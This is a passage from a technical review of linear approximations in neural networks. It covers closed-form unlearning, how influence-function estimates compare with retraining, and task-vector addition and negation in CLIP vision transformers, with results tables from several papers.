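*Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues, 2025) still uses the mixed-linear model, applying a closed-form deletion when the retained data are no longer available. It estimates H_r from the forgotten examples alone, by assuming that small weight changes affect the loss on the forgotten and retained examples by similar amounts. That assumption is least plausible when the forgotten examples are unusual, as mislabelled ones often are.

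For ordinary networks, researchers have largely moved to other methods. *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* (Qiao, Ding et al., 2025) warns that curvature estimates become noisy and numerically unstable in large non-linear models. For classifiers, it suggests a closed-form update to the last layer only, where the output is linear in the weights. For larger models, it replaces the inverse Hessian with a constant, which turns the update into ordinary gradient steps. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) describes the linearised methods as exact retraining within the linear model, but reports that most practical unlearning for language models optimises a substitute objective. *On Unlearning for Time-series Forecasting* (2026) notes that trained networks of finite width generally differ from their NTK predictions. Heavy computation and instability seem to have discouraged the use of closed-form methods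 at least as much as any measured failure of linearity.

### Influence functions in small and large networks

Influence functions answer the same question from a different anchor. Instead of reconstructing training from its starting point, they expand around the trained weights and estimate how the best weights would move if one example counted for less. For a dataset of N examples, the estimated change from deleting example z is

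Δθ = (1/N)H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here H is the Hessian of the average training loss, and ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the deleted example. Researchers usually replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is built from the Jacobian and the curvature of the loss, and add a damping term λI to make it invertible. For squared error, the version of the closed-form edit with one equation per weight uses the same kind of matrix.

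In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence-function estimates with actual retraining and found them generally more accurate for small, shallow networks. They began with networks trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, that were small enough for them to invert the exact Hessian. When they widened the network from 8 units to 50, the rank correlation between the estimates and the retraining results fell from 0.82 to 0.56. The correlation also fell as they added layers, while the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose.

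They then tested larger image classifiers. The correlations below are for the 40 most influential training images and the test image with the highest loss.

| Network | MNIST, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network (2,600 weights) | 0.87 | – | – |
| LeNet (44,000 weights) | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
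| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, the correlation fell as the networks became larger and deeper. Without it, LeNet had the lowest correlation on CIFAR-10, and three much larger networks had far higher ones. Each column also depends on a single test image, and the choice of image greatly affected the correlation. For LeNet on MNIST with weight decay, a test image with a typical loss gave a correlation of 0.29 instead of 0.51. The results are stronger evidence that the method can be unreliable than that its reliability follows a general rule about network size.

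The fall with depth fits the earlier theory that deeper networks need more width to stay linear. The fall with width is the opposite of what the NTK suggests, although 8 and 50 units are both very narrow by that theory's standards. Still, the small convolutional network, with only 2,600 weights, shows that linear methods can work on small networks. An estimate based on derivatives at its trained weights ranked the effects of deletion well. Deleting one example from thousands usually requires only a small change in output, which keeps κ low even in a narrow network.

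### Why the estimates disagree with retraining

Influence estimates can be inaccurate even when a network is exactly linear. Adding a penalty of λ = 0.5 on distance from the starting weights to the earlier two-example case gives each example an output of 0.75 after training on both. Retraining without one of them lowers its output by 0.42, to 0.33, but the influence function predicts a fall of only 0.16. The error arises because H still includes the deleted example, which makes the predicted change too small. Using the Hessian of the retained data alone, as *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting* does, gives exactly 0.42.

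In a linear model with squared error, the influence function predicts a fraction 1 − h of the true change in the deleted example's output, where h is how much that output would rise if the example's training target rose by 1. In this example, h is 0.625. As λ goes to zero, h goes to 1 and the network fits every target perfectly. The deleted example's gradient therefore goes to zero, so the influence function predicts no change, although the output actually falls by 0.5.

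*Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Zhang and Zhang, 2021) proves a general version of this for networks with one very wide hidden layer. Apart from a small correction, the relative error is at least s/(s + λ), where s is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel table. Weak regularisation therefore makes the estimate very inaccurate even at infinite width, which helps to explain why weight decay made such a difference in Basu and colleagues' experiments. Their network with five hidden units, trained on Iris, had a rank correlation of 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it.

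The same effect may explain some of the fall with width, because wider networks usually fit their training examples more closely. But an error that shrinks every estimate by the same factor does not change a correlation, so h would also have to vary between examples.

Zhang and Zhang got much better results from a formula that calculates the effect of deletion exactly in the infinite-width kernel model. They tested it on networks with 10,000 to 80,000 hidden units, trained on 5,000 images from two classes. For the 40 most influential images in CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the formula's predictions and the results of retraining rose from 0.86 at the smallest width to 0.96 at the largest. On MNIST it rose from 0.93 to 0.97. The formula, which follows the linear model from the start of training, therefore became more accurate as width increased, as NTK theory predicts. All these networks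 were very wide, so the experiment is little evidence of how accurate the formula would be with 50 units.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the disagreement with retraining into five parts:

- **Warm-start gap:** retraining from random weights can reach a different solution from retraining that starts at the trained weights.
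- **Proximity gap:** damping keeps the estimate close to the trained weights, while retraining has no such restriction.
- **Non-convergence gap:** if the original training stopped early, some of the change during retraining comes from the extra training.
- **Linearisation error:** the linear approximation differs from the response of the real network.
- **Solver error:** large networks require an approximate solution of the linear system.

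Across the experiments, from small fully connected networks to language models, the first three gaps accounted for most of the disagreement. Linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

Bae and colleagues therefore proposed a different target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To calculate it, they start from the trained weights and raise the loss on the deleted example, while penalising changes to the network's other predictions and movement of the weights. With squared error, this is close to an editor's objective of changing one output, preserving the rest and making a small edit. They compared influence estimates with the PBRF and with retraining on MNIST, using the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the predicted changes in test loss:

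| Network | Retraining from random weights | Retraining from trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The estimates predicted the effect of a local edit to the real, non-linear network well, but they predicted the effect of retraining poorly. This is encouraging for someone who wants to change a network's behaviour, but less useful to someone who must show that a network matches one that never saw the data. LeNet's result was also weaker when measured by rank correlation with the PBRF, at 0.52 compared with 0.99 for AlexNet.

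Bae and colleagues also varied the width and depth of a fully connected network. Linearisation error fell as width increased, in line with the NTK theory, and they found no strong relationship between depth and any of the five parts. The width result does not directly contradict that of Basu and colleagues, who measured the total disagreement with retraining, because that total can grow with width even as linearisation error falls.

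Their explanation does not fully account for the Iris results. Basu and colleagues retrained from the already trained weights, so there was no warm-start gap. They had trained the original networks to convergence and used the exact Hessian. Error in the expansion itself, including the part that comes from counting the deleted example in H, is therefore a more likely cause for Iris than for the large networks.

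Later work has mostly accepted the change of target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the PBRF for language models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) still relies on it. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) argues that there are theoretical reasons to expect fragility, but that the question remains open because the estimates are hard to test in large networks. Basu and colleagues had already run into this difficulty on ImageNet, where two more passes of ordinary training changed some test losses enough to hide the effect of deleting an image.

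Most of this evidence concerns deleting one example at a time. When Bae and colleagues removed a larger share of the training data, linearisation error rose sharply. Stronger damping reduced that error by keeping the weights closer to their trained values, but also moved the estimate further from what retraining would have produced.

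## Adding and subtracting task vectors in CLIP image models

A task vector is a much larger edit than deleting a few training examples, because it contains everything a model learned in a fine-tuning run. An editor may also want to add several task vectors at once. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used three versions of CLIP to test whether linearity explains why this often works.

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, pretrained on captioned images to give an image and its caption similar vectors. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's vector with those of phrases that name the possible classes, so it can attempt a new task without fine-tuning. The image encoders in these tests are vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and process the patches together. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 each have about 87 million weights and use patches 32 and 16 pixels wide, respectively.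 ViT-L/14 has about 300 million weights and uses 14-pixel patches.

### The addition and negation tests

The eight tasks were to recognise car models, textures, scenes, traffic signs, handwritten digits, house numbers and two kinds of aerial image. For each task, the researchers fine-tuned the image encoder for 2,000 steps of 128 images each and left the text encoder unchanged.

Task addition adds all eight task vectors, scaled by a shared coefficient α, to the pretrained weights θ₀, giving θ₀ + α(τ₁ + … + τ₈). The score is the average accuracy over the eight tasks. Task negation subtracts a single scaled vector, giving θ₀ − ατ. The goal is to lower accuracy on that task as far as possible while keeping accuracy on a control task, ImageNet, at 95% or more of its pretrained level.

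Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 on held-out training images. For addition, they chose the value that gave the highest normalised accuracy, which is the merged model's accuracy on each task divided by that of the model fine-tuned on that task alone. For negation, they chose the value that gave the lowest target accuracy while meeting the ImageNet condition. They tuned α separately for ordinary fine-tuning, post-hoc linearisation and linearised fine-tuning.

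The addition results show average accuracy, with normalised accuracy in brackets:

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 48.4% | 55.2% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4% (76.5%) | 75.5% (80.0%) | 85.1% (88.8%) |
| Post-hoc linearisation | 57.1% (81.9%) | 65.0% (85.2%) | 75.2% (90.0%) |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 76.5% (85.4%) | 81.3% (86.0%) | 88.5% (93.5%) |

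The negation results show the accuracy that remained on the target task, averaged over the eight tasks, so lower is better:

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 48.4% | 55.2% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.0% | 19.2% | 18.0% |
| Post-hoc linearisation | 14.8% | 10.8% | 12.1% |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 10.9% | 11.3% | 7.9% |

Every form of negation cost between 2.6 and 3.7 points of ImageNet accuracy.

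### Why the fine-tuning was not in the linear regime

With all three encoders, the vectors from ordinary fine-tuning did much worse on individual tasks in the linearised model than in the real network, so the fine-tuning had left the linear regime. Task arithmetic relied on more than the linear part of each change, because adding the same vectors in the linearised model instead of the real network lowered accuracy by 14.3, 10.5 and 9.9 points.

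Accuracy is only an indirect measure of curvature error, because a prediction changes only when the error is large enough to give a different class the highest score. The test also measures accuracy only at the end of fine-tuning, so it cannot show at what point the derivative became inaccurate.

Post-hoc linearisation nevertheless gave better negation and higher normalised accuracy than the real network. Both measures improve when tasks interfere less with each other, as they did in the linearised models. A model can score well on both without being good at individual tasks, because negation is meant to remove an ability and normalised accuracy compares a merged model only with its own single-task versions, which were weak here.

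Linearised fine-tuning kept this advantage and recovered most of the lost single-task accuracy. It beat ordinary fine-tuning by 3.4 to 5.8 points when task vectors were added, and lowered accuracy on the target task by a further 7.9 to 13.1 points when they were subtracted. It also helped a CLIP model with a convolutional encoder, raising its accuracy after addition from 79.1% to 81.1%.

Linearised fine-tuning did not help a ViT-B/16 pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs instead of captioned images. Adding task vectors gave 41.8% accuracy with linearised fine-tuning and 54.9% with ordinary fine-tuning, because the linearised model learned the individual tasks less well. With exact linearity, the loss in learning ability may therefore outweigh the benefit of reduced interference. One of the ordinary model's published scores must be wrong, however, since its normalised accuracy is lower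 than its absolute accuracy.

### Weight disentanglement and the kernel's eigenfunctions

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that task arithmetic requires weight disentanglement, not linearity. For an input x from task t, disentanglement means that

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α₈τ₈) = f(x; θ₀ + α_tτ_t)

For an input from none of the tasks, the output must equal the pretrained model's. The definition assumes that no input belongs to two tasks.

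A non-linear network can meet this condition. If each task vector changed only units that respond to its own task's images, its effect on those images could be highly non-linear without disturbing the other tasks. But the condition is close to a definition of successful task arithmetic, so it describes what an editor needs without explaining how a network comes to have it. It also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since task vectors that had no effect on any output would satisfy it.

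To measure disentanglement between two tasks, the researchers counted how often adding one task's vector changed the predicted class of an image from the other task. In ViT-B/32, these changes were rare near the pretrained weights but common when the coefficients scaling the vectors exceeded 1. In the linearised model, they stayed rare over a wider range of coefficients.

In a linear model, disentanglement reduces to J(x)τ_j = 0 for every input x outside task j, which linearity alone does not ensure.

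Whether the products can be zero depends partly on the kernel's eigenfunctions, the patterns of output change across inputs that a linearised model combines to fit a task. On a finite set of inputs, these are the eigenvectors of the kernel table. In the earlier two-input example, with a kernel overlap of 0.5, the eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), each of which affects both A and B. Combining them can still change A alone, but only if their effects on B cancel exactly. With no overlap, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are eigenvectors, so the model can change either output without cancellation.

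Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proved that a linearised model can do task arithmetic if it represents each task using only eigenfunctions that are zero outside that task's inputs, a condition they call eigenfunction localisation. Localisation is not always necessary, because the eigenfunctions' effects can cancel, but it is necessary when the eigenfunctions are linearly independent on each task's inputs.

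They then tested whether the kernel's eigenfunctions were localised in ViT-B/32, using kernel matrices for 200 images from each dataset. The eigenfunctions that represented a task were much stronger on that task's images than on those of a control task. This difference was much smaller in a randomly initialised ViT-B/32.

Infinite width does not guarantee localisation. If the inputs are spread evenly around a ring, the eigenfunctions of a randomly initialised, fully connected network are sine and cosine waves. Each wave extends around the whole ring, and different waves cannot cancel each other out over any section of it. Task arithmetic is therefore impossible in this case, even though the linearisation is exact at infinite width.

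### Task vectors from random initialisation

To find out whether disentanglement comes from the architecture or from pretraining, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition test with randomly initialised encoders. Before training, these averaged about 5% accuracy. The table shows the average accuracy after fine-tuning on one task, followed by the accuracy after adding all eight task vectors.

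| Encoder | Ordinary fine-tuning | Linearised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 48.5% → 5.5% | 27.8% → 3.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 40.6% → 4.5% | 24.7% → 4.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 18.0% → 4.8% | 24.8% → 6.1% |

The encoders had learned something about the individual tasks, but nearly all of it was lost in merging. The effects of the task vectors added exactly in the linearised models, yet the merged models still performed close to chance, so linearity alone was not enough. The test is less informative about the effect of model size, because the largest encoder learned the individual tasks poorly under ordinary fine-tuning, which the researchers attribute to overfitting.

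The anchor's pretraining mattered far more here than its number of weights. The smallest pretrained encoder reached 71.4% in the same test. *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025) tested image models that can choose only from a fixed list of classes, and found that addition worked better in models with more pretraining data and more parameters. MAE, a model pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, did worst, keeping only 73% of its single-task accuracy.

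### Does the linear approximation improve with size?

The loss from post-hoc linearisation fell from 14.3 points in ViT-B/32 to 10.5 in ViT-B/16 and 9.9 in ViT-L/14. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attribute the smaller losses in larger models to stronger kernel behaviour, arguing that each weight has to change less when a model has more weights. Favero's doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), which includes this study, presents the separation of tasks in weight space as a property of large pretrained models.

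However, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have nearly the same number of weights, so the three encoders cover only two sizes. The gap narrowed by 4.4 points in total, and 3.8 of those points came between the two encoders of nearly equal size. These differ mainly in patch width, which gives ViT-B/16 about four times as many patches per image. Tripling the number of weights then narrowed the gap by only 0.6 points.

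The single-task results are stronger evidence for an effect of model size. Dividing each method's absolute accuracy by its normalised accuracy gives a rough estimate of its accuracy on individual tasks. By this estimate, post-hoc linearisation lowered single-task accuracy by about 24 points in ViT-B/32, 18 in ViT-B/16 and 12 in ViT-L/14. The loss was about 6 points smaller in ViT-L/14 than in ViT-B/16, but the difference between the two smaller encoders was just as large.

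The explanation based on smaller changes to each weight is also incomplete because, as Liu, Zhu and Belkin pointed out, the total length of the change does not shrink with width. ViT-L/14 is also deeper than the other two models, as well as wider. It has 24 layers of width 1,024, while they have 12 layers of width 768, so its ratio of depth to width is 50% higher, which should make it less linear according to the theory for random weights. It also starts with much higher accuracy on the eight tasks, so fine-tuning probably has to change its outputs less, which would reduce the curvature error at any network size.

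Some of the improvement with size is unrelated to the accuracy of the approximation. After linearised fine-tuning, normalised accuracy was 85.4% in ViT-B/32, 86.0% in ViT-B/16 and 93.5% in ViT-L/14. All three models were exactly linear in their weights, so ViT-L/14 must have done better because its task vectors interfered less.

### Do smaller models gain more from enforced linearity?

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also report that the advantage of linearised fine-tuning shrinks as models grow. This advantage depends on how much interference the method removes and how much single-task accuracy it loses. It doesn't require the linearised model to approximate the real network, so the finding is separate from the claim that the approximation is worse in small models.

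Three later papers repeated the comparison as a baseline for their own methods: *Mastering Task Arithmetic* (Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues, 2025), *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), and *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*. The table shows how many points linearised fine-tuning added to the merged model's accuracy.

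| Paper | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues | 5.1 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| Yoshida and colleagues | 3.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | 4.4 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* | 5.3 | 5.0 | 3.5 |

The largest encoder gained the least every time, but it also had the smallest gap to close. In the results of Yoshida and colleagues, merging ordinary task vectors fell short of eight separately fine-tuned models by 19.5 points in ViT-B/32, 16.7 in ViT-B/16 and 9.7 in ViT-L/14. Linearised fine-tuning closed 20%, 19% and 19% of those gaps. The same calculation for *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* gives 30%, 32% and 38%. By this measure, enforcing linearity helped the smaller encoders no more than the largest one.

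### Penalising interference during fine-tuning

Since linearity leaves the products J(x)τ_j free, an editor can add a penalty that pushes them towards zero. For two tasks A and B, Yoshida and colleagues measure interference with a quantity they call τJp:

τJp = ½(‖J(x_B)τ_A‖² + ‖J(x_A)τ_B‖²)

The squared norms are averages over each task's inputs. In the two-input example, τJp is 0.25 if one editor considers only A and the other only B, and zero if each editor lists the other's input among those to preserve. Across pairs of the eight tasks, normalised accuracy tended to be lower when τJp was higher, with correlations of −0.80 in ViT-B/32, −0.84 in ViT-B/16 and −0.61 in ViT-L/14.

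Their method adds λ‖J(x)(θ − θ₀)‖² to the loss of linearised fine-tuning, with x drawn from the other tasks. This term limits how much the linearised model's outputs change on those tasks, as the inputs to preserve do in a closed-form edit. It likewise needs the other tasks' inputs but not their labels. To save computation, each training step uses inputs from only one other task.

The penalty raised accuracy after addition from 74.3% to 84.5% in ViT-B/32, from 78.7% to 87.6% in ViT-B/16 and from 85.8% to 90.8% in ViT-L/14. These results came within 3.3, 3.2 and 1.8 points of training one model on all eight tasks together. Removing interference improved accuracy considerably more than making the model linear, which had added only 1.8 to 3.9 points.

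The penalty also made the choice of α less important for addition. With α fixed at 1, merging ordinary task vectors in ViT-B/32 gave 19.9% accuracy, far below the pretrained model's 47.3%. Linearised fine-tuning gave 55.4%, and adding the penalty gave 84.2%. For negation, α still needed tuning. In ViT-L/14, the target accuracy was 15.1% at α = 1 and 3.7% at the best value.

An editor may not know every future task, so Yoshida and colleagues also tried penalising interference only with tasks the model had already learned. Accuracy after task addition in ViT-B/32 fell by less than a percentage point, to 83.6%. The editor still needs the earlier tasks' inputs, which may be private or expensive to store.

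*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* removes this requirement with a method called TAK. The average of ‖J(x)τ‖² over a task's inputs equals τᵀGτ, where G is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x). Someone with access to the data can calculate G once and share it instead of the images. The full G is far too large for this, because it has an entry for every pair of weights. TAK therefore ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's block by a Kronecker product of two small matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, this reduces about 350 billion entries to 1.2 million.

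TAK matched the τJp penalty in addition and did better in negation, especially in the smaller encoders. Calculating the matrices for all eight tasks took about four minutes. Fine-tuning with TAK took roughly a third as long as with τJp. Peak memory was 12.9 GB with TAK, 12.3 GB with τJp and 11.5 GB for linearised fine-tuning without a penalty. The matrices for ViT-B/16 took up about 550 MB, and compressing them to 70 MB lowered accuracy by about one point.

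The paper suggests that smaller models need the penalty more. TAK added 7.2 points to linearised fine-tuning in ViT-B/32, 6.3 in ViT-B/16 and 3.6 in ViT-L/14, but each gain closed about 60% of the gap that remained to separately fine-tuned models. The paper also found that ViT-B/32 was slightly more sensitive than ViT-B/16 to a shortcut that combines the matrices of several tasks. These two encoders have nearly the same number of weights, so this difference is not evidence about the effect of size.

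### Getting similar behaviour from an ordinary network

All these gains require using the linearised model after training as well as during it. Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026) found in *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* that linearisation increased the time for one inference step from 160 to 320 milliseconds in ViT-B/32 and from 364 to 1,152 milliseconds in ViT-L/14. Several methods therefore try to get the same benefits in the original network.

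The simplest method is to fine-tune only the attention layers, which exchange information between patches. Jin, Hou and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* to increase weight disentanglement. In the comparison that accompanied TAK, it did about as well as linearised fine-tuning when task vectors were added, and it used less memory than ordinary fine-tuning. Including the TAK penalty raised accuracy further, although the formula behind the penalty is exact only for a linear model.

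Sommariva and colleagues' method, DELTA, instead uses distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another. It trains a linearised teacher and an ordinary student side by side. The student learns the task and is also trained to match the teacher's activations just before the output layer. At each step, DELTA scales both task vectors by the same random fraction between 0.5 and 1, so the student learns to match the teacher along the second half of the path from the pretrained weights, not only at its end. Both models also have a curvature penalty similar to TAK's, but DELTA calculates it from a broad collection of images instead of the other tasks' data.

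OrthoReg, the method of Liu and colleagues, avoids Jacobians. It adds the penalty ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖², where ΔW is the change to one layer's weight matrix. This pushes the columns of ΔW to be perpendicular to each other and have unit length. Liu and colleagues argue that it also tends to make the task vectors for different tasks perpendicular, which reduces interference.

Each cell in the table below gives the average accuracy after addition, followed by the accuracy remaining on the target task after negation. The OrthoReg results come from separate runs, in which ordinary fine-tuning scored up to three points lower after addition than it did in the other runs.

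| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 73.5 / 20.4 | 77.0 / 20.4 | 84.5 / 18.1 |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 78.8 / 9.3 | 82.0 / 8.3 | 88.0 / 7.5 |
| Linearised with τJp | 85.6 / 6.7 | 88.6 / 4.7 | 91.1 / 3.7 |
| Linearised with TAK | 86.0 / 3.4 | 88.3 / 3.4 | 91.6 / 3.5 |
| Attention only | 78.2 / – | 80.4 / – | 88.2 / – |
| Attention only with TAK | 83.1 / – | 84.3 / – | 89.9 / – |
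| DELTA | 88.3 / 9.6 | – | 92.7 / 11.7 |
| Ordinary with OrthoReg | 73.4 / 18.6 | 77.7 / 19.5 | 88.2 / 16.3 |
| Attention only with OrthoReg | 80.9 / 15.7 | 83.4 / 14.8 | 90.4 / 14.7 |

DELTA gave the best addition results, and its students outperformed their linearised teachers, which scored 82.9% with ViT-B/32 and 90.7% with ViT-L/14. A network can therefore be suitable for task arithmetic without being exactly linear. The linearised models with penalties were still clearly better for removing abilities, however.

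Sommariva and colleagues also checked how linear the students had become by comparing the average activations of the eight fine-tuned models with the activations of a single model that had the average of their weights. The two are identical in a linear model, and they were nearly identical in the DELTA students, for both the smaller and the larger encoder. This is encouraging for editing small networks because it suggests that training can reduce curvature error without adding width. However, the test covers only combinations of the trained task vectors, and a closed-form edit may move the weights in a quite different direction.

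Sommariva and colleagues also tested the two parts of DELTA separately. With the curvature penalty, distillation added 4.1 points in ViT-B/32 but only 1.0 in ViT-L/14. They suggest that the larger encoder may already be close to linear because it is wider. The larger encoder also had less room to improve, but this can explain only part of the difference, because distillation closed about 48% of the remaining gap to separately fine-tuned models in the smaller encoder and 24% in the larger one. Without the penalty, however, distillation closed 39% of the gap in the smaller encoder and 45% in the larger one, so the evidence that enforcing linearity matters less in the larger encoder is mixed.

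DELTA moves the extra computation from inference to training. A training step took 3.9 times as long as in ordinary fine-tuning for ViT-B/32 and 3.6 times as long for ViT-L/14, and used about twice the memory. The finished student runs as fast as any ordinary network, so the method makes most sense when many people will use the merged model.

Training with OrthoReg takes fewer computing resources than training a linearised model, but it had smaller effects. When added to ordinary fine-tuning, it improved addition by 3.1 points in ViT-B/32, 2.3 in ViT-B/16 and 4.2 in ViT-L/14, so the largest encoder gained the most. Normalised accuracy rose much more, to 93.9% in ViT-B/32 and 100.1% in ViT-L/14. Liu and colleagues interpret the latter figure as showing almost no interference. Part of the rise in normalised accuracy came from weaker single-task models. Dividing absolute by normalised accuracy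 suggests that OrthoReg lowered single-task accuracy from about 91% to 78% in ViT-B/32 and from 94% to 88% in ViT-L/14.

The theory behind OrthoReg is that a well-pretrained network uses different internal features for different tasks, which would make the columns of its weight matrices perpendicular. Liu and colleagues found that the angles between columns in a pretrained ViT-B/16 cluster tightly around 90 degrees. This is weak support, because the angle between two random vectors with 768 entries also typically differs from 90 degrees by only about two degrees. The direct comparison of task vectors is more convincing. Ordinary fine-tuning produced noticeably similar vectors for several pairs of tasks, and OrthoReg made them much closer to perpendicular.

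## Predicting a merge from the pretrained model and from the fine-tuned one

When task vectors interfere, adding task B's vector to a model fine-tuned on task A changes the model's outputs on A's images. Predicting that change would avoid the need to build and test every merge. In the linear regime, derivatives taken at the pretrained weights would be enough, because the Jacobian would be the same at every point the merge could reach. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, tested this by making the same prediction from two anchors, the pretrained model and the model fine-tuned on A.

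### One prediction from two anchors

Write z_A(θ) for the logits on A's images, J_A(θ) for their Jacobian, and θ_A for the weights after fine-tuning on A. The prediction is

z_A(θ_A + ατ_B) − z_A(θ_A) ≈ αJ_A(θ)τ_B

where θ is the anchor. The term J_A(θ)τ_B is a Jacobian-vector product (JVP), the rate at which the outputs change as the weights move along τ_B. Software can calculate it in one pass through the network, carrying the derivative of each activation along with its value, so nobody has to write out the Jacobian. In a language model with 1.4 billion weights, a JVP took about 2.4 times as long as an ordinary pass.

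Hidekel and Raviv score each prediction by its drift cosine, the cosine of the angle between the predicted and actual changes in the logits. A score of 1 means the two changes point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The score ignores the size of the predicted change. Even when the predicted change is rescaled to minimize the error, a drift cosine of 0.95 leaves an error 31% as large as the actual change, and a drift cosine of 0.12 leaves an error 99% as large.

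The main experiment used CLIP ViT-B/32 and six tasks: handwritten digits, house numbers, traffic signs, satellite images, textures and CIFAR-10. The researchers fine-tuned a model on each task in the ordinary way and repeated this to get six independent sets of models, each with 30 ordered pairs of tasks. With α = 0.2, the average drift cosine was 0.949 when they took the derivative at the fine-tuned model and 0.122 when they took it at the pretrained one. The six sets gave similar values, from 0.936 to 0.958 at the fine-tuned model and from 0.107 to 0.133 at the pretrained one.

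This compares the outputs themselves, so it is more direct evidence that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the linear regime than the accuracy lost in post-hoc linearisation is.

The fine-tuned anchor gave useful predictions. At α = 0.2, the predicted accuracy was off by 0.13 percentage points on average, and 79% of the images predicted to change class did. Adding more of B's vector made the predictions worse. At α = 1, the drift cosine was 0.74 and the average accuracy error was 2.4 points, about half the error from assuming no change.

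### Distance and direction

Applying the same weight change twice to the four-unit network raised its output from 1 to 6 and then to 13. Suppose the first application stands for fine-tuning on A and the second for adding B's vector. The derivative along the weight change is 4 at the original weights and 6 at the fine-tuned weights. Adding B's vector actually raises the output by 7, so the derivative at the fine-tuned weights gives the better prediction.

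More generally, moving the anchor by d changes the derivative of an output along τ_B by about dᵀHτ_B, where H is that output's Hessian. This change depends on the direction of d as well as its length. In the four-unit network, changing both a and b to (2, 0, 2, 0) moves the weights as far as the first application did, but the derivative along the original weight change remains 4.

Hidekel and Raviv ran a similar control on CLIP. When they moved the anchor away from the fine-tuned model in random directions, by the distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained models, the drift cosine was still 0.945. When they moved it within the space spanned by the task vectors, the cosine was 0.665, so distance alone cannot explain why the pretrained anchor does so badly. They link the failure to movement along A's own task vector, though they describe their controls as empirical rather than causal.

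The result for random anchors is not very surprising, because in a space with 88 million dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, including the few along which the derivative changes quickly. Fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that affect the outputs, so a fine-tuning step can make the approximation much less accurate than a random step of the same length would.

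### How early the derivative turns

To find out when the pretrained derivative becomes inaccurate, Hidekel and Raviv recalculated J_A(θ)τ_B at intervals while a model was learning task A. The derivative's direction had turned by 45 degrees after a median of 16 training steps (range 13 to 22). The direction settled by about step 50 of 2,000, when the weights had moved only a fifth of their final distance from the pretrained model. The derivative's length hardly changed, ending at a median of 97% of its initial value, so rescaling the pretrained prediction would not correct it.

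The derivative along random weight changes turned just as early. Training on A therefore alters how the outputs respond to weight changes in general, not just to other tasks' vectors. The derivative also turned smoothly along the straight line from the pretrained weights to the fine-tuned ones, which rules out the winding path of training as the cause.

Merged models often include only a fraction of each task vector, so Hidekel and Raviv tested whether the pretrained anchor is safer when starting from θ₀ + 0.3τ_A instead of the full fine-tuned model. For a small addition of B's vector, the drift cosine was 0.29 with the pretrained derivative and 0.83 with the derivative at the starting point.

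Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect in networks trained from random weights. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, they report that the kernel of a small residual network changed quickly during the first two or three passes through the data and more slowly after that. They also switched from ordinary to linearised training at different times. Switching after three or four passes reduced the error by at least two thirds compared with linearising at the random starting weights. Switching after 30 to 90 of the 200 passes gave about the same accuracy as ordinary training. A brief period of non-linear training can therefore give a much better point at which to linearise.

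The early turn also limits a popular explanation of task arithmetic. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino et al., 2025) proves that after one pass of full-batch gradient descent, a task vector is the negative gradient at the pretrained weights times the learning rate, so adding several such vectors is the same as one step of joint training. Later passes add an error that depends on curvature and on the square of the learning rate.

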